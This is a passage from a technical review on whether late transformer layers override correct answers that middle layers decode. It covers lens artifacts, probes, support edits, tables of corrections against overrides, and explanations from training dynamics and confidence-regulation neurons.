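where the margin is the logit of one candidate minus that of the other. If the lens wrongly adds 3 to one candidate's logit whatever the prompt, the 3 cancels out.

Even with this precaution, the raw lens showed a swing of 0.72 towards the wrong answer in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B. Deng then copied the vector from a middle layer into a neutral prompt and ran the rest of the network on it. In this causal test the swing was 0.023, about thirty times smaller.

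The two measures may not share exactly the same scale, because they also differ in a model where the effect is clearer. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a swing of 0.49 under the lens and 0.13 in the causal test, while Llama-3-8B had 0.72 and 0.05. The effect therefore looks larger in Llama than in Qwen under the lens, but less than half as large in the causal test. A fixed difference in scale can't explain this reversal, so comparing model families with the raw lens is risky.

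A tuned lens doesn't settle the matter, because it can err in the other direction. When Deng trained one on questions of the same kind, the swing shrank, but it came back with a lens trained on general text. The lens trained on questions had apparently learned to make the later layers' correction itself.

Copying a vector into a neutral prompt is also a limited test for overrides. Suppose the lens shows the correct answer at layer 20. If the model gives that answer when the vector is copied into the new prompt, the vector carried the answer, and something about the original prompt helped override it. If the model gives a different answer, the lens may have been wrong, or the late layers may have overridden the correct answer again.

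### Facts that a model can't bring out

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) applied several of these controls together. They gave language models 500 questions from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They ran the main experiments on eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated them on five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion.

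They count a correct answer as readable if a tool can decode its first token from the layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the network, and as written if that token ranks first at the output among tokens that contain a letter or digit. The correct token did not rank first for 358 to 426 of the 500 questions, depending on the model.

When a model has to name a city, many cities become more likely at once, and the correct one may rank high just because it is a city. To count as readable, the correct token therefore had to outscore up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of answers to other questions of the same type. Ruscio and Thompson compared the highest score each candidate reached at any layer in the range, using the logit lens, a tuned lens, and a probe trained to separate correct answers from decoys. As a control, they trained a second probe in the same way but marked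 a randomly chosen candidate as correct.

| Tool | Failures in which the correct answer was readable |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2% to 41.8% |
| Tuned lens | 33.3% to 42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2% to 30.8% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10.0% to 14.9% |
| All of the first three | 9.8% to 16.0% |

A random guess among nine candidates is right 11% of the time, and the control probe did about as well. The trained probe was right two to three times as often. Neither luck nor the type of answer explains that difference, so the middle layers contain some information about the specific correct answer in a minority of failures.

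Different tools find the correct answer in largely different failures. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three tools found it in the same 13.4% of failures. That is more than the 4.6% expected if their results were unrelated, but less than half the share that each tool found.

None of these percentages measures how often overrides happen. The correct city can rank above eight decoys and still rank below the city the model eventually names, which might not be among the decoys.

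### Giving the answer more support

What does the correct token lack at the output? Ruscio and Thompson start from the margin between the correct token a and its strongest rival. Each logit is a product:

logit of a = π_a · ‖W_a‖

Here W_a is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, ‖W_a‖ is the length of that row, and π_a measures how far the final vector points in its direction. The length never changes, so for a given token everything depends on π_a, which they call the answer's support. In each failure, they raised the support to T, the median among questions that the model answered correctly, by changing the final vector h to

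h′ = h + (T − π_a) · u_a

where u_a is the row scaled to a length of 1. Suppose the row has a length of 2 and the support is 5, so the correct token has a logit of 10 and loses to a rival with 14. If T is 8, the correct token's logit rises to 16. The rival's row may point partly in the same direction, which might lift the rival to 15, but the correct token now wins. A rival that started at 16 would have risen to 17 and stayed ahead.

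This edit put the correct token first in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures in the eight main models. Moving the vector equally far in a random direction did so in at most 0.6%. Setting the rival's support to the usual level for strong rivals in successful answers worked in no more than 7.6%. Results varied more among the Qwen3 models, from 47.0% in the smallest to 85.4% in the largest.

These high rates don't prove that the correct answer was almost there, because whoever makes the edit has to supply that answer. The edit would probably work for a wrong city too, since any token with as much support as a typical winner has a good chance of winning. Raising the support of a decoy would be a better control than random directions, which don't test this possibility. Ruscio and Thompson point out that the edit also works on failures in which the correct answer was not readable.

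Most of the rescued tokens also failed to lead to a correct answer. When the researchers made the edit during text generation, the right first token appeared in 82.7% to 92.5% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%. Sometimes the first token also begins another answer of the same type, as when two authors share a first name. If the complete answer had been available and had only lost to a rival, the model would probably have finished it more often. The first token may even have helped the model find some of the correct answers, because a first name narrows down the possible authors.

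The edit rescued answers that were readable with the logit lens less often than unreadable ones, whereas it should have rescued them more often if they were close to becoming the model's output. Ruscio and Thompson tested this by matching each readable failure to an unreadable one with a similar margin. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit rescued 75.2% of the readable answers and 91.5% of the unreadable ones. The difference was in the same direction in all eight models, but was statistically significant in only five.

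Arithmetic may explain part of this. A correct token with a logit of 10 trails a rival at 12 by the same margin as one at 14 trails a rival at 16. If the rivals' logits don't change, raising both correct tokens to 15 puts the first ahead of its rival but not the second. In the Qwen3 models, readable answers had more support than unreadable ones at about the same margin. In Qwen3-4B, the original rival stayed ahead after the edit in 50% of readable failures and 20% of unreadable ones. Ruscio and Thompson caution that stronger rivals may not be the full explanation.

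### What happens to the signal

If the late layers had erased a readable answer, removing it earlier should not change the output. Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction of the correct token at the layer where it was strongest under the logit lens. This reduced the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. They treat the result as provisional because their analysis matched some records by question text. Results for the Qwen3 models, which don't have this flaw, were similar. At least part of the signal therefore reaches the output, but it is too weak there to make the correct token the model's answer.

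Common words may have an advantage over the correct answer, but it rarely decides the outcome. The average final vector in these experiments gives frequent tokens higher logits, and it favours the winning rival over the correct token in 66.9% to 82.1% of failures. Some of that lean is inevitable, because the rival is by definition the token that scored highest. Removing the direction associated with word frequency made the correct token win in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for random directions. In the Qwen3 models, it did no better than removing random directions.

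Comparing prompts reveals more about the late layers. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases in which the model answered a question correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. They ran the model on the failing format, but three quarters of the way through the network, they replaced the last token's vector with the one from the successful format. The remaining layers then ran as usual. This produced the correct first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases, while using a vector from a different question did so in at most 12.0%.

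In most of these failures, the vector was already worse before the last quarter of the network. When the late layers received a vector that supported the right answer well enough, they usually kept that answer, even though they still had access to the failing prompt. This suggests that they don't routinely override strong correct answers to such questions.

The late layers do contribute to the difference between the two formats. Replacing only the outputs of the late MLPs with those from the successful run gave the correct token in 50.0% to 90.0% of cases. These MLPs seem to add support for the correct answer in a successful run, but too little in a failing one. If so, the answer loses because the later layers don't promote it enough, rather than because they override it. All of this evidence comes from a single collection of questions and covers only the first token of each answer.

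### An extra normalisation

An earlier version of the same study reached a different conclusion because of a coding mistake. The software that runs these models returns one vector for each layer, and the last vector has already gone through the final normalisation. Ruscio and Thompson normalised it again before decoding it, which applied the learned scales twice.

With the extra normalisation step, the decoded top token matched the model's real one in 16% to 88% of test cases, depending on the model. After the correction, it matched in 96% to 100%. The match had been worst in Qwen2.5-3B. The earlier version reported that raising the answer's support almost never helped in that model, but in the corrected version it works in 90.7% of failures. The researchers also changed the prompts and the selection of questions, so the extra normalisation may not account for the whole difference. They withdrew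 their claim that models fall into two groups, one in which answers lack support and another in which rivals are too strong.

A mistake like this can make overrides appear where none exist. If a researcher decodes the middle layers properly and distorts only the last one, correct answers will seem to vanish at the end. Comparing the decoded last layer with the model's actual output would reveal the problem.

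### A search for late suppression

If late layers push answers down, it should be possible to find the components that do it. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (June 2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for such components in Qwen3-4B and didn't find them. Most of their study is about how the model trades off present and future rewards, but in one experiment the model had to classify goals as short-term (cooking a warm dinner for the family) or long-term (becoming a top chef in the city).

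The researchers used 160 pairs of goals that the model classified correctly. They copied internal values at the last token from the run on one goal into the run on the other, and measured how the probabilities of "short" and "long" changed. Most of the decision forms between layers 20 and 27 (of layers 0 to 35), but the wrong answer's probability keeps falling after that. The attention parts mainly raise the right answer's probability, so the researchers suspected that late MLPs lower the wrong answer's.

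Copying the output of one MLP at a time didn't support this. The effects on the wrong answer were small, and some had the opposite sign. The largest effect came from the last layer's MLP, which made the wrong answer more likely when the right one was "long". Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the decline comes from many small contributions spread across attention parts and MLPs.

There may have been little suppression to find, since raising the right answer's logit lowers the wrong answer's probability even if the wrong answer's logit stays the same. The experiment looked for suppression of wrong answers on questions the model got right, so it doesn't directly test overrides. Patching one component at a time can also miss suppression when several components do the same job. The result still counts against the idea that late layers generally contain a single component for suppressing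 answers, at least in this model and task. GPT-J's false induction heads, which promote a particular wrong label, may be a better guide to what an override looks like in a language model.

The same study gives another reason for caution about probes. A probe using vectors from layers 19 to 31 could detect with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained an error, yet the error barely affected the model's confidence in its output.

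### Recognising an answer

Other researchers have found that models contain factual knowledge they don't express. The most careful measurement comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, who define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and the score is

K = pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher / all pairs

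If a question has 2 correct phrasings and 10 wrong answers, there are 20 pairs. A method that ranks 15 of them correctly gets a K of 0.75.

Gekhman and colleagues compared two ways of ranking a model's answers to a question. External methods use only the model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or to "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. The internal method is a probe that reads the model's vectors for the question together with a proposed answer. If the probe ranks answers better than every external method, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

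"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. A probe trained to recognize correct answers from the model's internal states beat the best method based on its outputs by 40% on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model hadn't produced it in any of the 1,000 attempts.

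That last figure is hard to explain by luck. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions, so the probe picked out the correct answer for about one in six of those questions. With 50 different wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the correct answer first only 2% of the time.

But the correct answer was already among those the probe scored. People often recognise a name that they can't recall, and these results suggest that something similar happens in models. The results don't show that the correct answer ranked first, or was even readable, at a middle layer while the model was generating its answer. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms, so Gekhman and colleagues have found a useful signal for judging finished answers. An override, though, concerns an answer that the network is still computing.

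A model can also contain signs that its answer is wrong without containing the right one. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on the internal values of six models to predict whether an answer was correct. The classifiers were right about 75% of the time, but most of the answers from some models were correct anyway. For Llama-3-8B, a classifier that used the logit lens was right 78% of the time, compared with 70% for always predicting that the answer was correct. A classifier may also succeed by detecting that a question is obscure, which doesn't indicate what the right answer is.

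### Tests for an override

A claimed override should pass these tests:

1. When the researcher applies the decoding tool to the last layer, it reproduces the network's real output.
2. The correct answer ranks first at a middle layer, among all the answers that the network could give, on a question that the network finally gets wrong. Averages over many questions don't show this, and neither does a win over a few decoys.
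3. The researcher chooses the layer in advance or on separate questions, and the correct answer leads there more often than other losing answers do.
4. Changing the question so that a different answer becomes correct moves the lead to that answer. This rules out a layer that favours the same answer every time.
5. The lead also appears with a tool that has different weaknesses, such as a tuned lens trained on general text.
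6. Removing or replacing specific late components restores the correct answer, and does so much less often in errors where no middle layer had it.

The first three tests need little more than the data a layer-by-layer study already collects. The sixth is the hardest and the only one that identifies a cause. Steering Leela passes it only in part, because the steering also solved many puzzles that no layer had solved.

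## How often do later layers correct an error instead of making one?

Late layers can override some correct answers and still improve a network overall if they correct more errors than they cause. Leela's last layer, for example, discards winning moves in some puzzles but adds about 600 Elo points to the network's playing strength. To judge the late layers, researchers have to count both the errors corrected and the errors introduced on the same questions.

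### Two cells out of four

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and a researcher compares the leading answer at one middle layer with the answer at the output.

| | Right at the output | Wrong at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the middle layer | 550 (kept) | 50 (overridden) |
| Wrong at the middle layer | 150 (corrected) | 250 (wrong both times) |

The middle layer is right on 600 questions and the output on 700. Only two of the four cells affect the difference:

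change in accuracy = (corrected − overridden) / all questions

If later layers correct 150 of 1,000 answers and override 50 that were already correct, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. The gain would be the same with 100 corrections and no overrides, or with 300 corrections and 200 overrides. Rising accuracy therefore doesn't rule out overrides, and accuracy can stay flat despite hundreds of them if there are equally many corrections. If accuracy drops by 5 points, the later layers must have overridden at least 50 correct answers out of the 1,000.

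*Correction and Corruption* (2026) applies the same table to models that revise written answers and converts the two cells into rates. In the example, the correction rate is 150 out of 400 wrong answers, or 37.5%, and the corruption rate is 50 out of 600 right ones, or 8.3%. The more accurate the middle layer is, the less the later layers can gain. If it is right 95% of the time, correcting every error would offset the loss of only one in 19 right answers.

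Some well-known measures of overthinking count the correct answers that later layers override but not the errors that later layers correct. Kaya and colleagues counted an image as correct if the final answer or any of the internal classifiers was right. The resulting score exceeded ordinary accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and by 13 and 14 points on two sets with many more classes. *Zero Time Waste* (2021) defines "hindsight improvability" as the share of the inputs one classifier gets wrong that at least one earlier classifier got right. Neither measure can fall as researchers include more layers.

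### Counts of both changes

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Paths Not Taken* how often a layer and the final output were both right, both wrong, only the layer right, or only the output right, for several of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B. They gave the model 2,385 factual prompts, on topics such as the main religion of Thailand, in languages such as Japanese and French. The model tends to produce the answer in English first and translate it in the last layers, so they scored the middle layers in English and the output in the language of the prompt.

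| Middle layer | Kept | Overridden | Corrected | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 279 | 225 | 229 | 1,652 |
| 21 | 385 | 407 | 123 | 1,470 |
| 22 | 407 | 460 | 101 | 1,417 |

Between layer 20 and the output, 454 answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the number of right answers rises only from 504 to 508. If the comparison starts at layer 21 instead, overrides outnumber corrections by more than three to one. Whether the late layers seem harmless or destructive can therefore depend on which middle layer is compared with the output.

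Many of these overrides are probably failed translations. A model that ranks "Buddhism" first at layer 21 still has to produce the Japanese word, and when Lu and colleagues asked the model only to translate the answers, it got 56.1% right. They also computed the average difference between its vectors for translation prompts and for factual prompts, and added it to the residual stream. This raised the share of correct English answers that led to a correct final answer from 39.6% to 67.7%. The scoring may also overstate the middle layers' accuracy, because it accepts a token that is only a fragment of the correct English answer.

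The late layers look better on ordinary text. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) examined how GPT-2 Small, an early model with 12 layers, predicts the next token of Wikipedia articles. On 77,950 tokens for which seven neurons associated with predictable text were all active, the last MLP moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, about two corrections for every override. Yet it lowered the correct token's average probability by 2 percentage points on these tokens. When four or fewer of the seven neurons were active, it raised the average probability.

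In Balogh's results with a tuned lens, the correct token leads in 16.2% of cases halfway through the network, in 39.0% at the output, and in 47.0% at one or more layers. Overrides can therefore affect at most 8.0% of tokens, the difference between 47.0% and 39.0%. If all of those tokens were right at the halfway point, only 8.2% of tokens would be right at both points, and the later layers would have had to correct another 30.8% to reach 39.0%. Corrections in the second half of the network therefore outnumber overrides by at least 3.85 to one. Over the last layer alone, where accuracy rises from 37.3% to 39.0%, the same calculation gives a minimum ratio of only 1.2 to one. A tuned lens tends to hide overrides, so the true ratios could be lower.

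*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares each layer's predictions with the next layer's in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in the blanks of a text over many passes. In late layers, wrong predictions became right more often than right ones became wrong. But the test covered only ten maths problems, and a prediction counted as right if it matched the model's own finished text. If that text was wrong, a change from the correct answer to the model's wrong one would be counted as a correction.

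*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that, on average, adjacent layers partly cancel each other's contributions, though this does not necessarily change which answer ranks highest.

The later layers of vision-language models also shift predictions in both directions. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) examined questions where a picture and the accompanying text conflict. In 85% of the wrong answers, the later layers moved the prediction towards the text. In 89% of the right answers, they moved it towards the picture or left it steady. Some of this contrast is inevitable because the cases were sorted by final answer, but a late change of direction doesn't by itself indicate an error.

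### Answers that late layers rescue

Deng's *Wrong Before Right*, which found that the raw logit lens badly misreads Llama, is mainly a study of late corrections. It covers 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Of its 278 pairs of prompts, 200 reverse a value, 48 add an explicit negation and 30 change whether something is permitted. Deng defines the wrong-dip as the furthest that D_l, the first prompt's margin minus the second's, moves to the opposite side of zero from its final value:

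wrong-dip = largest value of −s · D_l between 25% and 90% of the network's depth

where s is +1 if D is positive at the output and −1 if it is negative. If D passes through 0.5, −1.2 and 2 on its way to a final value of 4, the wrong-dip is 1.2.

Suppose the first candidate is correct for the first prompt and the second candidate is correct for the second. If a layer ranks the correct candidate higher on both prompts, the first margin is positive and the second is negative, so D is positive. A negative D therefore means that the wrong candidate leads on at least one prompt. But layers with no information would also produce small random values of D on both sides of zero, and the wrong-dip picks out the most extreme one, so a small dip is weak evidence that the model ever ranked the wrong answer higher.

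"Wrong" here means opposed to the model's final answer. The models get at least 97% of the pairs right at the output, so the dip almost always reflects later layers correcting an error. If later layers overrode a correct answer, this measure would count the correct middle layers as wrong.

In the Qwen2.5 models, the dip also appeared when Deng copied middle-layer vectors into a neutral prompt, so it was not just an artifact of the lens.

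If the late layers correct these answers, weakening those layers should do the most harm where the dip is large. Deng multiplied everything the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the 278 pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. But 11.0% of answers flipped in the third of pairs with the largest dips, compared with none in the third with the smallest. On a separate set of 200 pairs about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, at 6.7% and 0%.

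When Deng deleted late layers from Qwen2.5-7B, the pairs whose answers flipped had an average dip of 1.22, compared with 0.43 for the others. When Deng instead rounded the weights throughout the network to a few possible values, the size of the dip did not predict which answers flipped, so the dip doesn't simply mark answers that any damage would change. These results are good evidence that late layers correct specific errors. They can't show whether late layers correct more errors than they cause, because a model that gets 98% of 278 pairs right makes only about six errors that late layers could have caused.

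The link between the size of the dip and flipped answers is less clear when models write freely. On 96 pairs of short everyday scenarios, Deng removed the late layers' contributions from Qwen2.5-7B and scored the answer options by their probability. Answers flipped in 48% of the pairs with the largest dips and in none of those with the smallest. In an earlier test where the model wrote its own answer, the figures were 50% and 36%, a difference that could be due to chance.

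### The effect of further training

Deng also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The table shows how much tuning changed the average dip, measured by copying vectors into the neutral prompt.

| Model | Change in dip | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | No |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | Yes |
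| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | No |

Instruction tuning made the larger Qwen2.5 models rely more on late corrections and Llama-3-8B rely on them slightly less. Llama's dip on these prompts was already close to zero, so it had little room to shrink. On the pairs about who did what to whom, Llama had a clear dip of 0.29, compared with 0.47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

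How much a model depends on late corrections can change without affecting its accuracy. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B in two ways on the same task. Training only on the final answers raised the dip from 0.129 to 0.360, while adding a penalty for favouring the wrong answer in the middle layers lowered it to 0.043. Both versions answered every question in a held-out test correctly, so the model did not need to favour a wrong answer first to do this task.

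### When is a leading answer only a default?

Counting corrections and overrides makes sense only if the leading answer at a middle layer reflects the question. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that it often reflects little more than which tokens are common. They applied a tuned lens to four open models with up to 8 billion parameters as the models continued Wikipedia passages. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the", made up more than 75% of the leading predictions, compared with about a third at the output. Almost 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer, including nearly all predictions of rare tokens.

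Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing first and refining later. The guesses might partly come from the tuned lens, which does best by predicting common words when a vector contains little information. With the plain logit lens, frequent tokens are a minority of early-layer predictions. The researchers therefore trained a tuned lens in which "the" counted a thousand times less than usual. "The" was still the second most frequent early prediction, which suggests that the lens had not created the pattern simply because the word was so common in its training data.

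Defaults also appear when a model has to choose from a fixed set of answers. Gupta and colleagues used MMLU questions, which have options A to D, and film reviews to label "positive" or "negative". The valid options rise to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the network, and the model begins to settle on one of them only after that. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading option on MMLU questions keeps changing, with some preference for "A" in the middle layers. On the reviews, "positive" is ahead on average until the last layer.

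An activation-patching test supports the division into two stages. The researchers copied the vector at the answer position from a film review into an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The tuned lens predicted the depth of this switch well in three of the four models but failed in Llama3-8B, where "neutral", which was not an option, ranked among the top candidates for reviews.

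If a middle layer favors the same answer on every question, the counts in a table of corrections and overrides can be meaningless. Suppose the layer ranks "A" first on all 400 questions, each of the four letters is correct 100 times, and the model's final answer is right 70% of the time regardless of which letter is correct. The table would show 210 corrections and 30 overrides, even though the layer's answer never depended on the question.

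| | Right at the output | Wrong at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the middle layer | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong at the middle layer | 210 | 90 |

A quarter of the 120 final errors look like overrides, even though the middle layer did not use the question. The 210 apparent corrections are also meaningless, because the middle layer produced no real answer for later layers to correct.

The output is right 70% of the time in both rows, which is a clue that the middle layer has no information about the answer. If it did, the output should be right more often when the middle layer was right. In Lu and colleagues' data, the output was right in 55% of cases where layer 20 was right and 12% of cases where it was wrong, so the leading English words at that layer were probably more than random guesses. But a layer that favours one answer by default would also produce a gap if that default persisted to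 the output. Researchers can check for this by comparing only questions with the same correct answer. A layer that always favours "A" would then be right on every question in the "A" group and wrong on all the others, so no group would show a gap.

A model can switch abruptly from its default to its answer. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of 100 multiple-choice questions. In each model, they looked for the layer where the eventual answer rises most sharply in the ranking of the four options, which was layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Before this layer, accuracy is mostly close to the 25% expected from guessing, so when the correct option ranks first that early, it is usually by luck.

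Accuracy rises between the decision layer and the output in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rises by 14 to 17 points on three of the sets but falls from 41% to 32% on the fourth, which has graduate-level questions. On at least nine of those 100 questions, the correct option must therefore have been in the lead at the decision layer and lost it by the output, though some of those leads were probably luck because both scores are close to guessing.

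## Why would training produce layers that discard correct answers?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss, which is high when the network gives the right output a low probability. A layer that raises the loss on some inputs can therefore persist if it lowers the loss more on others. This explains why overrides are possible, but not which answers the late layers discard or which components discard them. Researchers have proposed several causes, some related to what training rewards and others to the components that carry out the override, and more than one may be at work.

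### A prior that pays on average

Suppose that a late layer receives practically the same vector for 100 different inputs, so it has to treat them all alike. A familiar answer is right for 90 of them and an unusual one for the other 10. If m is the final log-odds of the familiar answer against the unusual one, the average loss is

loss(m) = −0.9 · ln σ(m) − 0.1 · ln σ(−m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

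The loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.9, or m = ln(90 / 10) ≈ 2.2. Suppose the earlier layers favour the unusual answer by 1, so m starts at −1. To minimise the loss, the late layer has to shift m by 3.2 against the unusual answer.

| | Loss on the 90 inputs | Loss on the 10 inputs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the late layer (m = −1) | 1.31 | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| After the late layer (m = 2.2) | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |

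The late layer corrects 90 wrong answers and overrides 10 correct ones. A researcher who tests the network only on those 10 inputs will see the late layer only make answers worse. Chess puzzles and pictures of three-legged ostriches are roughly this kind of test, because researchers choose them for their unusual answers.

The example works only because the late layer cannot distinguish the 100 inputs. If the earlier layers favoured the unusual answer in just the 10 cases where it is right, that preference would be part of the vector the late layer receives, and the layer could learn to preserve it. A prior can therefore explain the loss of a reliable answer only if the layer has not learned to use that information, perhaps because such inputs are rare in training.

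If this account is right, the size of the late change should depend on the training data. If the familiar answer were right for 99 of the 100 inputs, the best final log-odds would be 4.6, and the layer would have to shift the margin by 5.6. If the familiar answer were right for only 40, the unusual answer should remain the more likely one.

The best evidence comes from chess, where Leela's last layer moves away from the training target on forgotten puzzles but towards it on solved ones. The evidence from language models is weaker. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction associated with word frequency, they rarely recovered the correct answer, but a model could have priors about many things besides word frequency.

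The example also doesn't explain why a prior would take effect late. A network could start with the familiar answer and change it only if there is enough evidence, which is how Vankadaru and DuTell's vision-language models seem to work. In that case the unusual answer may never rank first, so later layers would have nothing to override.

### No reward for being right early

The usual training loss depends only on the final output, so training adjusts the middle layers only through their effect on that output. If two networks always give the same final probabilities, they have the same loss, even if the correct answer ranks first from layer 20 onward in one and only at the last layer in the other. The loss therefore doesn't reward a middle layer for ranking the correct answer first, or later layers for keeping it there.

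Deng's fine-tuning experiments support this. Two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B answered every test question correctly, although one's middle layers favoured wrong answers much more strongly than the other's.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) point out in *Encoded but Not Decoded* that training also doesn't push middle layers to store information in the format that the output step uses. A network may therefore have information that never becomes a leading answer. They tested this with sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is to leave, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John is. A model that picks the nearest name gets the first sentence right and the second wrong.

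The test had 24 sentences of each kind, divided equally among English, Chinese and German. When Qwen3-14B had to choose the right paraphrase, it was correct 95.8% of the time on sentences like the first and 58.3% on sentences like the second. A probe was correct 100% of the time on both. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about the second kind correctly 25.0% of the time, while the probe reached 90.3%.

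Probe accuracy stayed high through the final layers, so the late layers hadn't erased the information. But the researchers reported results from the probe's best layer, and the probe used the vectors at the names and the verb, not at the position where the model answers. The results show that the model had information it didn't use, as one would expect if training doesn't reward early answers, but not that earlier layers favored the right name and later layers overrode it.

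Training doesn't directly reward the middle layers for favouring the correct answer. This can explain why later layers don't preserve that answer's lead, but not why they would reduce it. Adding a loss at the middle layers could test this explanation, but it would also teach those layers to favour the familiar answer. Overrides could then become rarer simply because the middle layers make the same mistakes as the output.

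### Layers that cancel the layer before

Another proposal is that layers suggest possible features of a token's meaning and that the next layer removes the wrong ones. It comes from *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, which compares what different layers add to the residual stream. The study measures the cosine similarity of two contributions a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

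The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2 over roughly 100,000 tokens. If two contributions with this similarity are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The average was not negative for layers further apart.

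A similarity of −0.2 is large for vectors with 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3.1-8B. The similarity between two random vectors with that many numbers typically differs from zero by only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Training produces the pattern, which was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of pretraining and appeared by 21%.

To check that the second layer responds to the first, the researchers changed the size of the first layer's contribution. Doubling it made the second layer oppose it more strongly, and removing it made the second layer add something similar to what was missing. They also calculated how the second layer reacts to small changes in different directions, and found that it cancelled some parts of the first layer's contribution almost completely and reinforced others by about half.

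The paper illustrates the idea with the token "202" in the number 1,808,202. One layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as possible sizes of the number, and the next might use the surrounding digits to remove the first two. The researchers say they have not tested this interpretation. Their measurements show that one layer cancels part of another's contribution, but do not show that the cancelled part was a wrong candidate.

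If such a process removed a correct answer by mistake, the answer should lose support in the layer right after the one that promoted it. In many reported overrides, the correct answer instead stays ahead for several layers before it loses. Cancellation between neighbouring layers is also strongest in the first two-thirds of a model's layers, so it doesn't explain overrides in the last layer. It is absent from GPT-2, yet Balogh found that the last MLP of GPT-2 Small pushed thousands of correct tokens out of first place, so overrides can happen without it.

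### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some late components seem to keep a model from being overconfident. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies single neurons in the last MLP of several models. One group, called entropy neurons, adds large vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they barely change any logit directly. But these vectors make the residual stream longer, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number, which brings the logits closer together.

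Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 12 and a wrong answer has a logit of 10. If an entropy neuron makes the vector 25% longer, the logits shrink to 9.6 and 8. The correct answer's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.83, but it is still the more likely answer. Entropy neurons therefore can't cause an override by themselves.

Training would favor such neurons because a confident wrong prediction has a very high loss, while slightly less confidence in a right one barely raises the loss. Stolfo and colleagues saw this effect when GPT-2 Small processed repeated text in its prompt. The model became very confident about the next token, and one neuron reduced that confidence. Limiting the neuron to its usual activity lowered the entropy of the output, a measure of its uncertainty, by up to 70%.

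A researcher who measures only the correct answer's probability can mistake hedging for suppression. The last MLP of GPT-2 Small, for example, lowered the correct token's average probability in some of Balogh's tests even though it corrected more errors than it caused.

Later work supports the proposed role of normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 that work without normalisation. Entropy neurons had no effect in these models, which were overconfident.

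Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency. Unlike entropy neurons, they can change how tokens rank. If one token's log frequency is 3 higher than another's, a neuron that adds 0.5 to the logit per unit of log frequency raises the more common token's logit by 1.5 relative to the other's. That is enough to override a rarer correct answer that led by 1.

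In Pythia-410M, the neuron examined most closely makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, so it counteracts the prior that this mechanism appears to implement. The model apparently predicts common tokens too often, and this late neuron partly compensates. A late component that adjusts for frequency may therefore make an unusual answer more likely.

### Suppressing a copy

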